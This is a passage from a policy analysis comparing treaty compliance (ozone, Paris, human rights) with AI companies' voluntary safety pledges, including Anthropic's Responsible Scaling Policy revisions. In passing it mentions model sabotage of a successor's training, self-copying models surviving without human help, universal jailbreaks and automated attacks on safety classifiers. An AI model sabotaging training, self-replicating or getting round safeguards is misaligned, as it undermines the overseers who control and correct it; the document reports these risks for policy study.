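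Outsiders can also check compliance by measuring the air, without inspecting factories. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others soon traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

### Pledges under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 also includes a rule meant to deepen obligations, which diplomats often call its ratchet mechanism. Every five years each country must submit a pledge, known as a nationally determined contribution, that "will represent a progression" beyond its last one. The members also review their collective progress every five years. The first review was in 2023, and the next is due in 2028, according to National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030*.

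Each government, however, writes its own pledge and decides for itself what counts as progress. The other members can't vote to tighten that pledge, and a country that misses its target or leaves the agreement faces no trade penalty. The agreement obliges a country to submit a pledge but not to fulfill it.

Countries have mostly followed the procedure, though often late. By the end of September 2025, only 60 had submitted their third-round pledges, which cover the years to 2035, according to UN News' *New climate pledges do little to correct global warming projection, UN warns* (2025). About two thirds had done so by October 2026, when the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published its latest annual report on the gap between pledges and goals. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives the main figures, all relative to emissions in 2025.

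| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cut needed to return to 1.5°C of warming by 2100 after the smallest overshoot still possible | 18% | 45% |
| Cut if countries carry out their latest pledges in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |

Among the G20 group of large economies, only Mexico strengthened its 2030 target in its latest plan. The new pledges can also be less demanding than they look. Russia and Turkey submitted pledges in 2025 that appeared weaker than their existing policies, according to The Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025), and analysts thought that China would meet its target easily. A country with targets this easy to meet can announce a stricter one every five years without ever having to change its policies.

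Yet the outlook for warming has improved. UN News reports that projected warming this century was between 3 and 3.5°C in 2015, and UNEP now expects 2.8°C under current policies. Part of the improvement came from technology, with solar capacity growing seven times faster than in UNEP's 2015 scenarios. Government policy has also helped. UNEP's review of more than 220 evaluations linked carbon taxes and emissions trading to emissions 5 to 13 per cent lower than they would have been otherwise. These figures don't show how many governments adopted such policies because of a pledge. Some wanted cheaper energy or cleaner air, and their pledges may have recorded what they already planned to do.

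At the November 2026 climate summit in Antalya, governments argued over whether they could go back on earlier wording. They had agreed in Dubai in 2023 to move away from fossil fuels. The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected a draft of the main political statement that didn't explicitly mention fossil fuels, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports that the EU said it couldn't support a text that weakened earlier commitments. The summit ended without the statement.

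The Dubai promise gave the objectors agreed wording to defend, and governments that wanted something weaker couldn't get it adopted. But the promise didn't lead any government to go further, and defending it meant losing the rest of the statement. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for a network that campaigns on behalf of developing countries, blame the EU for the collapse and say that many developing countries would have accepted the text. They also report that governments failed to agree on guidance about what national pledges should contain, which might have made it harder to submit an empty one.

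### What American withdrawal showed

The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020 under President Trump, rejoined in 2021 under President Biden, and left again in January 2026, a year after Trump gave notice. Under Biden it had pledged to cut emissions to at least 61 per cent below their 2005 level by 2035. Emissions had fallen by about 17 per cent when the second Trump administration abandoned the target, according to The Nation Thailand.

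Besides leaving the treaty, the administration ordered coal plants to stay open, ended tax credits for wind and solar projects and relaxed fuel-efficiency rules for vehicles, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026). American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, by far the largest increase of any country, NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) reports. Because each country had set its own target, no other country was obliged to make up the difference. UNEP had calculated in 2025 that doing so would require other countries to cut a further two billion tonnes a year, the Jamaica Gleaner (2025) reported.

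Snyder and Borghard's objection fits this case well. Trump had campaigned against the agreement, and voters who agreed with him had no reason to punish him for breaking another president's promise, which they hadn't wanted. Most other governments did not copy him. Every G20 member except the United States, Argentina and Saudi Arabia has submitted a new plan with a target for 2035. The US retreat reduced the total effort, but the procedure survived.

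Withdrawal also distorted the statistics. The gap between what countries had pledged and what their policies would achieve appeared to narrow in the 2026 report, largely because UNEP had removed the American pledge from the calculation. The same problem affects any measure of how well AI companies keep their promises, because a company that withdraws a promise it was going to break makes the industry's record look better.

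### Human rights treaties and the people who quote them

In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui studied 153 states between 1976 and 1999 to see whether governments that had ratified more of the UN's main human rights treaties went on to kill, torture and imprison fewer of their opponents. They found no such improvement, and in some of their analyses the governments that had ratified more treaties behaved worse. Ratifying made a government look respectable, and the UN committees that oversaw the treaties could do little more than ask for reports and comment on them. The gap between what these governments ratified and what they did is an example of decoupling, which Meyer and Rowan had described in organisations.

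In the same study, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found that governments treated people better where citizens had more ties to international non-governmental organisations. They called this combination of findings the "paradox of empty promises". A government may sign a treaty without meaning it, but activists can then quote the treaty, embarrass the government abroad and support people inside the country. The study is weaker evidence on whether the ties or the better treatment came first, since a government that lets its citizens join such organisations is probably less repressive to start with.

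Beth Simmons (2009) was more hopeful in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*. She found that human rights treaties helped most in countries that were partly democratic or changing their form of government. People there had something to gain from a treaty and some chance of using it in court or in protests, whereas people in stable democracies mostly had the rights already and people in harsh dictatorships could not safely demand them.

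Part of the bad result may also come from how conduct was measured. Christopher Fariss (2014) argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* that the monitors who wrote annual reports on each country had become stricter and better informed, so the same conduct earned a worse score in 1999 than in 1976. After he corrected for this, states that had ratified the treaty against torture had better records on average than states that hadn't. Outside assessors of AI companies are likely to become stricter too, so a company's score could fall even if its conduct hasn't worsened.

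### Promising what one would have done anyway

By the 1990s several scholars of international law had noticed that states keep most of their treaties most of the time, although they are seldom punished for breaking them. Some concluded that penalties mattered little and that states mainly needed help and clear rules to comply. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) objected in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* that states comply so often because they mostly sign treaties that require little they wouldn't have done anyway. They argued that an agreement should be judged by how far it moves a state from what it would otherwise have done.

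Two invented countries show the difference. Suppose that neither would have changed its emissions plans without its pledge.

| | Emissions without a pledge | Pledged level | Actual emissions | Kept its pledge? | Effect of the pledge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Country A | 90 | 92 | 90 | Yes | 0 |
| Country B | 110 | 80 | 90 | No | −20 |

Anyone who counted kept promises would praise A and criticise B, although only B's pledge did any good. Nobody can observe the first column, so an analyst has to estimate it from the country's earlier plans or from similar countries that made no pledge.

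Downs and his colleagues also argued that the more a treaty requires, the more a state can gain by cheating, so demanding treaties need stronger penalties. The same reasoning applied to Tarn's safeguard. If this reasoning is right, high compliance with a treaty that has no penalties suggests that the treaty asks for very little.

*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Jana von Stein, 2005) describes a real case of this kind. Members of the International Monetary Fund can formally promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Simmons had earlier found that states that made this promise restricted payments less often. Von Stein found that those states were already moving toward fewer restrictions before they signed, and once she allowed for this, much of the promise's apparent effect disappeared.

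In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom compared agreements that admit everyone at the start with agreements that a few keen states set up and then open to others. In their model, the second approach usually leads to stricter rules because reluctant states have no say in the original terms. The European Union expanded this way, requiring new members to adopt its existing law. The Seoul pledge on AI took the opposite approach, as 16 companies with very different attitudes to safety signed the same text at the start.

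### Which of these conditions hold for AI companies

The ozone agreements deepened the most of these cases. Four or five cases are too few to tell which features were decisive, but some of the differences between them are large enough to be worth looking for in AI.

Unlike the Montreal Protocol on ozone, the Paris Agreement lets each member write its own next obligation. AI companies' safety frameworks are closer to Paris, but weaker in one respect, because a company can openly loosen its framework and still be following its own rules. No group of companies can vote to tighten everyone's thresholds at once.

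Countries lost trading partners if they stayed outside the Montreal Protocol, and they stayed out of the EU's market if they failed to meet its conditions. The Seoul pledge imposed no comparable loss for missing its deadline. Governments or large customers could create one, for example by buying models only from companies that admit auditors.

Substitutes made it much easier to give up CFCs, because manufacturers could still sell refrigerators. Some AI safeguards also let companies keep selling their products. A company with good classifiers can sell nearly the same model with less danger, and the classifiers may get cheaper. A company that pauses a training run has no comparable substitute. Promises about testing, filtering and security are therefore likely to deepen sooner than promises to stop training.

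Breaches are also harder to detect in AI, because no outside measurement like air sampling can show how a company tested its model. Evaluators and employees who can speak freely might press companies to follow their safety frameworks, as activists have pressed governments to honor human rights treaties. But activists' power to embarrass a government depends on having somewhere to take a complaint, and an employee who quotes the framework to a manager can usually turn only to the board or the press.

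AI companies come closest to meeting the condition of new evidence of harm, given the break-ins of summer 2026. The AI industry also resembles the CFC industry in that a handful of companies train the most capable models, as a handful made most of the world's CFCs, so an agreement wouldn't need many signatures. But CFCs brought DuPont only a small part of its income, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on their models for most of theirs.

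## Whether AI companies have done what they pledged

Outsiders have had time to check the pledges of 2023 and 2024. Public documents confirm that companies did about half of what they promised the White House, and most of the Seoul signatories eventually published a safety framework. But for several of the most important promises, nobody outside the companies can tell whether they complied.

### The White House pledges

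Wang and colleagues made the most complete check of the 2023 pledges. They covered all 16 signatories: the seven companies of July 2023, the eight that joined that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the pledge, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the others in discussion with their colleagues.

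The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 24 and Google with 23. Apple came last with four, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---:|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can identify them | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can do, their limits and their risks | 64% |
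| Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 55% |
| Share information about dangers with governments and one another | 53% |
| Test models by attacking them, using insiders and outsiders (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

The paper gives two different averages for weight security because it scores Palantir inconsistently. Its main table gives Palantir full marks, but its introduction lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero. Weight security ranks last with either average.

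The score for marking AI-generated content is too generous, because half of the signatories got the points without making any models that produce sound or images. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 per cent. Marking is still the best-kept promise, as the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes it.

The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. Signing early probably did little by itself. Six of the seven July companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes technical advice on meeting such commitments, and those six averaged 74 per cent. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37, below the September average. (Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, so there may have been few people left to keep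 the promises or write about them.)

### What a low score means

Only the promise of public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company could have kept the other seven promises without publishing evidence and scored zero on them. This matters most for weight security, since describing a company's defences in detail could help a thief. If only half of the companies that kept a promise published evidence of it, a score of 35 per cent would mean that 70 per cent had kept it. Nobody knows what fraction actually published evidence, and it probably differs between promises.

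Some promises also made little sense for the companies that signed them. The White House asked companies that mostly used other people's models to make the same promise to protect model weights as companies that built their own. If such a company scored zero on this promise, it may have had few weights worth protecting.

Scores can be too high as well. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum on AI safety because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US government. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms makes some of the abuse there impossible to detect. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, partly because the pledge was too vague for a stricter test. The two scorers disagreed on nearly a quarter of the yes-or-no questions after reading the same documents,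 so the one-point gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is little evidence of a real difference.

The zeros for public reporting are more damaging because that pledge was a promise to disclose. Every company described what its models could do, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published safety evaluations that met the researchers' standard. Even OpenAI lost points for not reporting its model's limitations or suitable uses.

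Some of these companies could argue that the pledge did not cover their flagship models. The July 2023 pledge applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version only to models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model at the end of 2024. A company whose flagship did not meet the relevant condition may not have had to publish a report, but its pledge would then have required very little.

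### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul pledge is easier to check because it called for a specific document by a set date. Sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework by the summit in France, which opened on 10 February 2025. MLex (2025) reported that the British government added Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI to the list of signatories three days before the deadline.

The Midas Project (2025), a technology industry watchdog, graded the original 16 just after the deadline and found that ten had not met every part of the pledge. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B−, and six companies got an F. The ten included Mistral, which had published no framework, but also Meta and xAI, which had published frameworks that the Midas Project considered incomplete. An early copy of METR's list marks xAI's as a draft. The count of ten therefore overstates how many companies missed the deadline.

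*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reports that twelve companies had a framework by May 2025, and METR still counted twelve that December. On METR's December list, the 20 signatories divide as follows:

| | Signed in May 2024 | Added in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
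| Published something related | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published neither | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM had summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight failures out of 20, which matches METR's list if the IBM and Samsung documents don't qualify. In June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

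Publishing a framework is the easiest part of the Seoul pledge to verify. Checking whether a company follows its framework is much harder, partly because, as Stelling and colleagues found, the wording is often too vague to show what would count as a breach. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of whether they were following their frameworks.

The signatories also promised to be open about how they carried out their commitments, which led to a dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model to the public on 25 March 2025, calling the release experimental, but did not publish a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, until 16 April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking the Seoul pledge. Google replied that it was meeting its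 commitments. The Seoul text required transparency but set no date for publishing a model's test results, so Google could defend the delay by pointing to the wording. The critics had the stronger argument about the pledge's purpose, because people using the model in those three weeks faced the same risks whether or not the release was labelled experimental.

Companies were also slow to keep an earlier promise of access. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let the British government test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements that let the US government's AI Safety Institute test their models directly. A company's failure to keep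 a promise one year is therefore weak evidence that it never will.

### Grades from the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is an American nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI. The July 2026 edition of its index, the fourth, covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, using company documents, press investigations, test results and a survey. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

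| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

These grades measure how safe the reviewers think a company's practices are, and the reviewers looked for many things that companies never promised. DeepSeek received an F, but it did not sign the pledge at Seoul and so could not have broken it. OpenAI's fall was tiny, since its score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

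The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Some had made their restraint depend on what competitors did. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the review panel, went further, saying that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That is his reading of the new policies, and a company that no longer promises to pause may still do so.

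The institute is far from neutral. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was scientific consensus that it could be safe. One of the index's indicators is whether a company endorsed that statement, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns, and quotes Mistral's objection that the index penalises companies that release their weights so that customers can add their own safeguards.

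This is a good reason to treat the grades with caution, but it hardly affects the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old policies with the new ones. The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they disclose too little.

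### Promises that pay

Companies may keep the promises that help their business and neglect those that only cost them money, much as members of Responsible Care apparently reduced accidents but not pollution. Public reporting is the best test of this, because a company's silence is itself evidence that it hasn't kept its pledge. All 16 White House signatories described their models' abilities, which also advertises the product. Eleven published no adequate safety evaluations, which are expensive to run and may put customers off. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology and its limits, which would have brought it little benefit.

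The record on red-teaming, which means testing a model by attacking it, fits this reading too. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum had documented red-teaming by their own staff, but of the other ten companies, only Nvidia had. A company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users has more to lose from an embarrassing failure than one that sells software to offices. However, the six also had the most powerful models and the largest safety teams, so they may have tested more because there were more problems to find.

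Weight security has the lowest score, even though stolen weights would be a disaster for the company that made them. That score is probably a poor guide to how well companies guard their weights, because they also benefit from keeping their security measures secret. The scores for rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses are harder to reconcile with the theory that companies keep promises that are profitable to keep. These rewards are a cheap way to find flaws, and a company has to advertise them for anyone to respond, yet half of the signatories scored zero. One could argue that those companies didn't expect the rewards to be profitable, but inferring this from their inaction would make the theory impossible to disprove.

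The weakened pause pledges are the strongest evidence that companies keep easier promises and loosen more demanding ones. A pause would require the largest sacrifice from a company, and four leading companies loosened their pledges to pause while continuing to test their models and publish results. The White House scores support the same conclusion on the whole, though less clearly.

### Whether outside scoring changes behaviour

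Weak pledges could become stronger without a law if companies keep promises better once outsiders start grading them. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He also pointed to the number of companies that now answer it. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies took part in the December 2025 edition, which the institute called a first. Five of nine took part in 2026, but xAI, which had answered before, did not.

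Answering a survey is a small concession, and the grades provide little support for Tegmark's claim. Among the eight companies graded in both of the last two editions, one grade rose, three stayed the same and four fell. In 2026 the institute added indicators on harmful incidents and military work and brought in a new reviewer, so some companies' grades might have fallen without their behaviour getting worse. Companies might also have behaved worse if nobody had been grading them.

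METR, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute have all publicly named Mistral as a company without a safety framework. A framework could be short, and a dozen published examples were available to copy, but Mistral had still not produced one by June 2026, so publicity evidently wasn't enough. Some companies did update their frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute notes that legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union were approaching, and these may have mattered more than its grades.

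Even a real rise in scores could be misleading, because a company can gain points by writing down what it already does. Anthropic, for example, has a web page that lists its voluntary commitments beside the steps it has taken on each. Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies do the same, which would make their promises easier to check but could also raise their scores without changing their conduct. To separate better conduct from better documentation, a researcher could pick some promises at random to score in public, and have auditors with inside access check all the promises before and after. If scoring works, companies should improve more on the promises they know outsiders are grading.

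Scores may have more effect through the people who use them. Wang and colleagues cite research on an older index that ranks technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. The researcher reviewed internal documents, interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 campaign groups, and concluded that the rankings had given social movements clear and newsworthy information. Campaigners still need someone who can act on that information, such as a large customer or a legislator.

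### Why a kept promise may not lead anywhere

Voluntary commitments can lead to deeper obligations only if companies keep their earlier promises, at least eventually. If a company can ignore a promise for years and receive only a lower grade, the promise gives others little leverage to ask for more. Mistral signed the commitments at Seoul, but this has done little to help people who want it to accept an auditor.

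A company that does in 2026 exactly what it promised in 2023 has not taken on a deeper obligation, and may not even have changed what it was doing. Wang and colleagues have no scores from before July 2023, so they can't tell how much of the 53 per cent resulted from the pledges.

Counting kept promises can also hide weakened commitments. All four companies that weakened the pause pledges in their frameworks remain on METR's list of companies that published a framework, because they kept their promise to publish.

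## What happened when models reached the thresholds in safety frameworks

A company gives up little by publishing a safety framework until one of its models nears a threshold. The company must then add the promised safeguard, hold the model back or change the framework. Anthropic's choices are the easiest to follow because it lists its changes to the RSP. By July 2026 it had issued nine versions, the latest being *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

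### The promise to pause and its exceptions

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next capability level and the safeguards for that level weren't ready. The second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes this as a public promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without first making the risks acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeats the sentence.

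A footnote to Anthropic's promise to pause made an exception for reckless rivals, and Anthropic widened that exception in October 2024. GovAI explains that the 2023 version covered only an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to stop it. From 2024 Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, though it would then press the US government to regulate. The original exception might never have applied, but the wider one would apply whenever a capable competitor was less careful, which is fairly common in a competitive industry. Anthropic therefore weakened the promise 16 months before withdrawing it, though many people continued to treat it as firm.

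Anthropic also made its tests less frequent and less specific in October 2024. It extended one of the intervals between comprehensive tests from three months to six, and it dropped a sixfold buffer between its current models and a threshold because it thought the science could not justify a precise number. Under the first version of its policy, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. Under the second, such a model would only have prompted more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic argued that testing every three months had left its staff too little time to improve the tests, which may well be true. It also added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research, and began compiling the evidence on capabilities and safeguards into reports for the people deciding on a launch.

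In 2023 Anthropic also promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. On 31 March 2025 it announced that it would no longer commit to defining the tests for the next level in advance, saying that dangerous capabilities do not naturally arrive in neat groups. Less than two months later it released a model with ASL-3 safeguards and no public definition of ASL-4. A spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" (*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*). Anthropic said it had ruled out that the model needed ASL-4, but outsiders had no full description of what that level covered. The company technically broke no rule, because it had changed its policy before the release. Revising a commitment openly in this way was also Tarn's most profitable choice while its rivals were not bound.

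### The safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It could no longer rule out that the model could seriously help someone with basic scientific training make a chemical or biological weapon, so it treated the threshold as crossed, although it had not established that the model had this ability. The ASL-3 safeguards included new classifiers, exemptions for vetted users, and rewards for people who found ways around the classifiers. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave its systems, which would slow down anyone trying to copy a large model's weights.

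This is probably the clearest case of an if-then commitment leading to demanding work, and it also led to further obligations. Anthropic wrote a report on the new safeguards that month, found it useful, and in 2026 made broader reports of the same kind a regular duty. Something similar happened with sabotage, in which a model harms the company's own work, such as by corrupting the training of its successor. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on this risk for every clearly more capable model, and it published one for Opus 4.6. In both cases an earlier step seems to have helped cause a larger one. Neither case clearly passes the refusal test, since nothing suggests that Anthropic would have rejected the later reports if someone had proposed them in 2023.

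Eight days before the launch of Opus 4, however, Anthropic had made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet. Previously, the only insiders the standard did not require protection against were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 extended this exemption to all state-compromised insiders and to sophisticated insiders acting for themselves. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets round a model's safeguards) was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights.

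Those are fair points about likelihood, but a single insider who put stolen weights online would also give many people a model without safeguards. The timing is also a reason for suspicion, because Anthropic relaxed the requirement just before it had to comply. Nobody outside the company knows whether it could have met the older version.

### What Anthropic removed and added in version 3.0

Anthropic replaced most of the old structure on 24 February 2026 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It kept its existing safeguards but withdrew several promises about future ones. It dropped the pledge not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and it removed the higher AI Safety Levels (ASLs) as future requirements. Protecting model weights against theft by states, which the research organisation RAND calls Security Level 4, became a recommendation to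 the whole industry. Anthropic's promise to write an "affirmative case" that a model able to do an entry-level researcher's job was acceptably safe also became a recommendation, in modified form.

A promise to delay survives in an appendix, for what Anthropic calls "highly capable" models. In version 3.4 it works as follows.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and clearly no rival will have one soon | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
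| Every rival that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A careless rival has such a model or soon will | No promise to delay |

The last row describes the situation that people worried about competition have had in mind since 2023. The promise is also narrow because a model counts as highly capable only if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A model that made new biological weapons much easier to design would not trigger a delay for that reason alone, though Anthropic would have to apply safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3. In April 2026 the company added that it might pause in other situations, and it now says it would "strongly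 consider" doing so, which expresses an attitude more than a commitment.

GovAI's reviewers point out that Anthropic also reversed its starting point. Under the old policy, the company began with a high level of protection and could lower it if rivals fell short. Under the new one, it begins with a lower level and raises it only if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Having to justify lowering safeguards puts a company in a more awkward position than having to wait for a reason to raise them, even if the two policies would sometimes lead to the same decision.

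In return, Anthropic took on new disclosure duties. It must maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals and publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must state the overall danger from the company's models, including some unreleased ones, and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board must approve the report, and so must the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body set up to help keep the company to its mission. Outsiders must review a report when it covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that the public could not judge its conclusions.

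### The dispute over the withdrawn promise

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: the thresholds had turned out to be much harder to apply than it expected, the US government had turned against regulation, and the safeguards planned for the higher levels looked impossible for one company to build alone. RAND says that its next level, Security Level 5, is "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher ASLs loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

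Biology illustrates the first reason. By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing these tests doesn't show that a model would help someone succeed in a laboratory. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. More powerful models were also available by the time such trials finished. The company could apply safeguards as a precaution, but it had little evidence to persuade other companies or governments to do the same. The original plan had relied on the danger being clear to everyone when a model reached a threshold.

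Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had pushed for the change for about a year and that some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work. According to GovAI's summary of the argument, one distortion was that the company had a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could force it to pause. Karnofsky says the revision mainly corrected design flaws, and that neither a new danger nor a sudden loss of hope in regulation prompted it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that on the day Anthropic published version 3.0, the US defence secretary gave the company until the end of the week to loosen its limits on military use. If Karnofsky had already been pushing for the revision for a year, the ultimatum probably did not cause it.

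Critics objected less to the reasoning than to what Anthropic had let people believe. One recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. Karnofsky accepted that the company was responsible for this impression. He also said that he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what or who had made important plans based on those promises, and he noted that his own earlier writing had discussed escape clauses. The critics replied that people who read a promise to delay "if needed" would not expect it to lapse whenever a rival failed to delay too.

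In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on and made it harder for labs and governments to trust one another in future. He credits the company with announcing the policy change before it had to act on the old policy, but thinks a company with good reasons for breaking its word should still face consequences. In a second *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* post, he argues that little in the new policy constrains a launch, because Anthropic promises to make a strong argument for safety and then decides for itself whether the argument is strong.

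Anthropic can defend the policy's wording because the exceptions were in the footnotes, but the critics have the better case about the impression it gave. The policy's main sentence was unconditional, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had called such policies "pauses done right", and GovAI's reviewers, who broadly accept the change, say that Anthropic failed to correct people who took the promise as binding.

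Those reviewers were negative at first and became more positive after studying the details. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They thought the company could keep its promise and fall behind, keep it and then use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They preferred that Anthropic drop the promise, because using the exception would have given it a reason to claim that its own contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't. But they thought a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger that might have moved governments to act, whereas governments would not react the same way if Anthropic found the risk too high in a Risk Report and justified the launch anyway. They also thought Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before releasing models above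 a certain capability.

The change evidently damaged Anthropic's reputation with some people. UA.News' *More than 80 experts warn investors ahead of Anthropic's IPO* reports that in November 2026, just before the company listed its shares, more than 80 researchers, executives and academics called it reckless, and critics said it had weakened its safety commitments. But the listing went ahead, so Anthropic could withstand whatever backlash came from withdrawing the promise.

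### How the roadmap's goals fared

The roadmap is a test of whether goals that a company calls nonbinding can still lead it to do the work. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists the goals that the company had completed, changed or dropped by 19 October 2026. The target dates below are the ones Anthropic first set.

| Goal | First target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Study how long to keep customers' data for safety purposes | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; Anthropic then chose not to set a follow-up goal |
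| Work out what extreme security would involve | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that checks which model weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved, by Anthropic's account |
| Keep training in line with Claude's published constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, with some of the work less extensive than planned |
| Build an automated attack on its own classifiers that beats human testers | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

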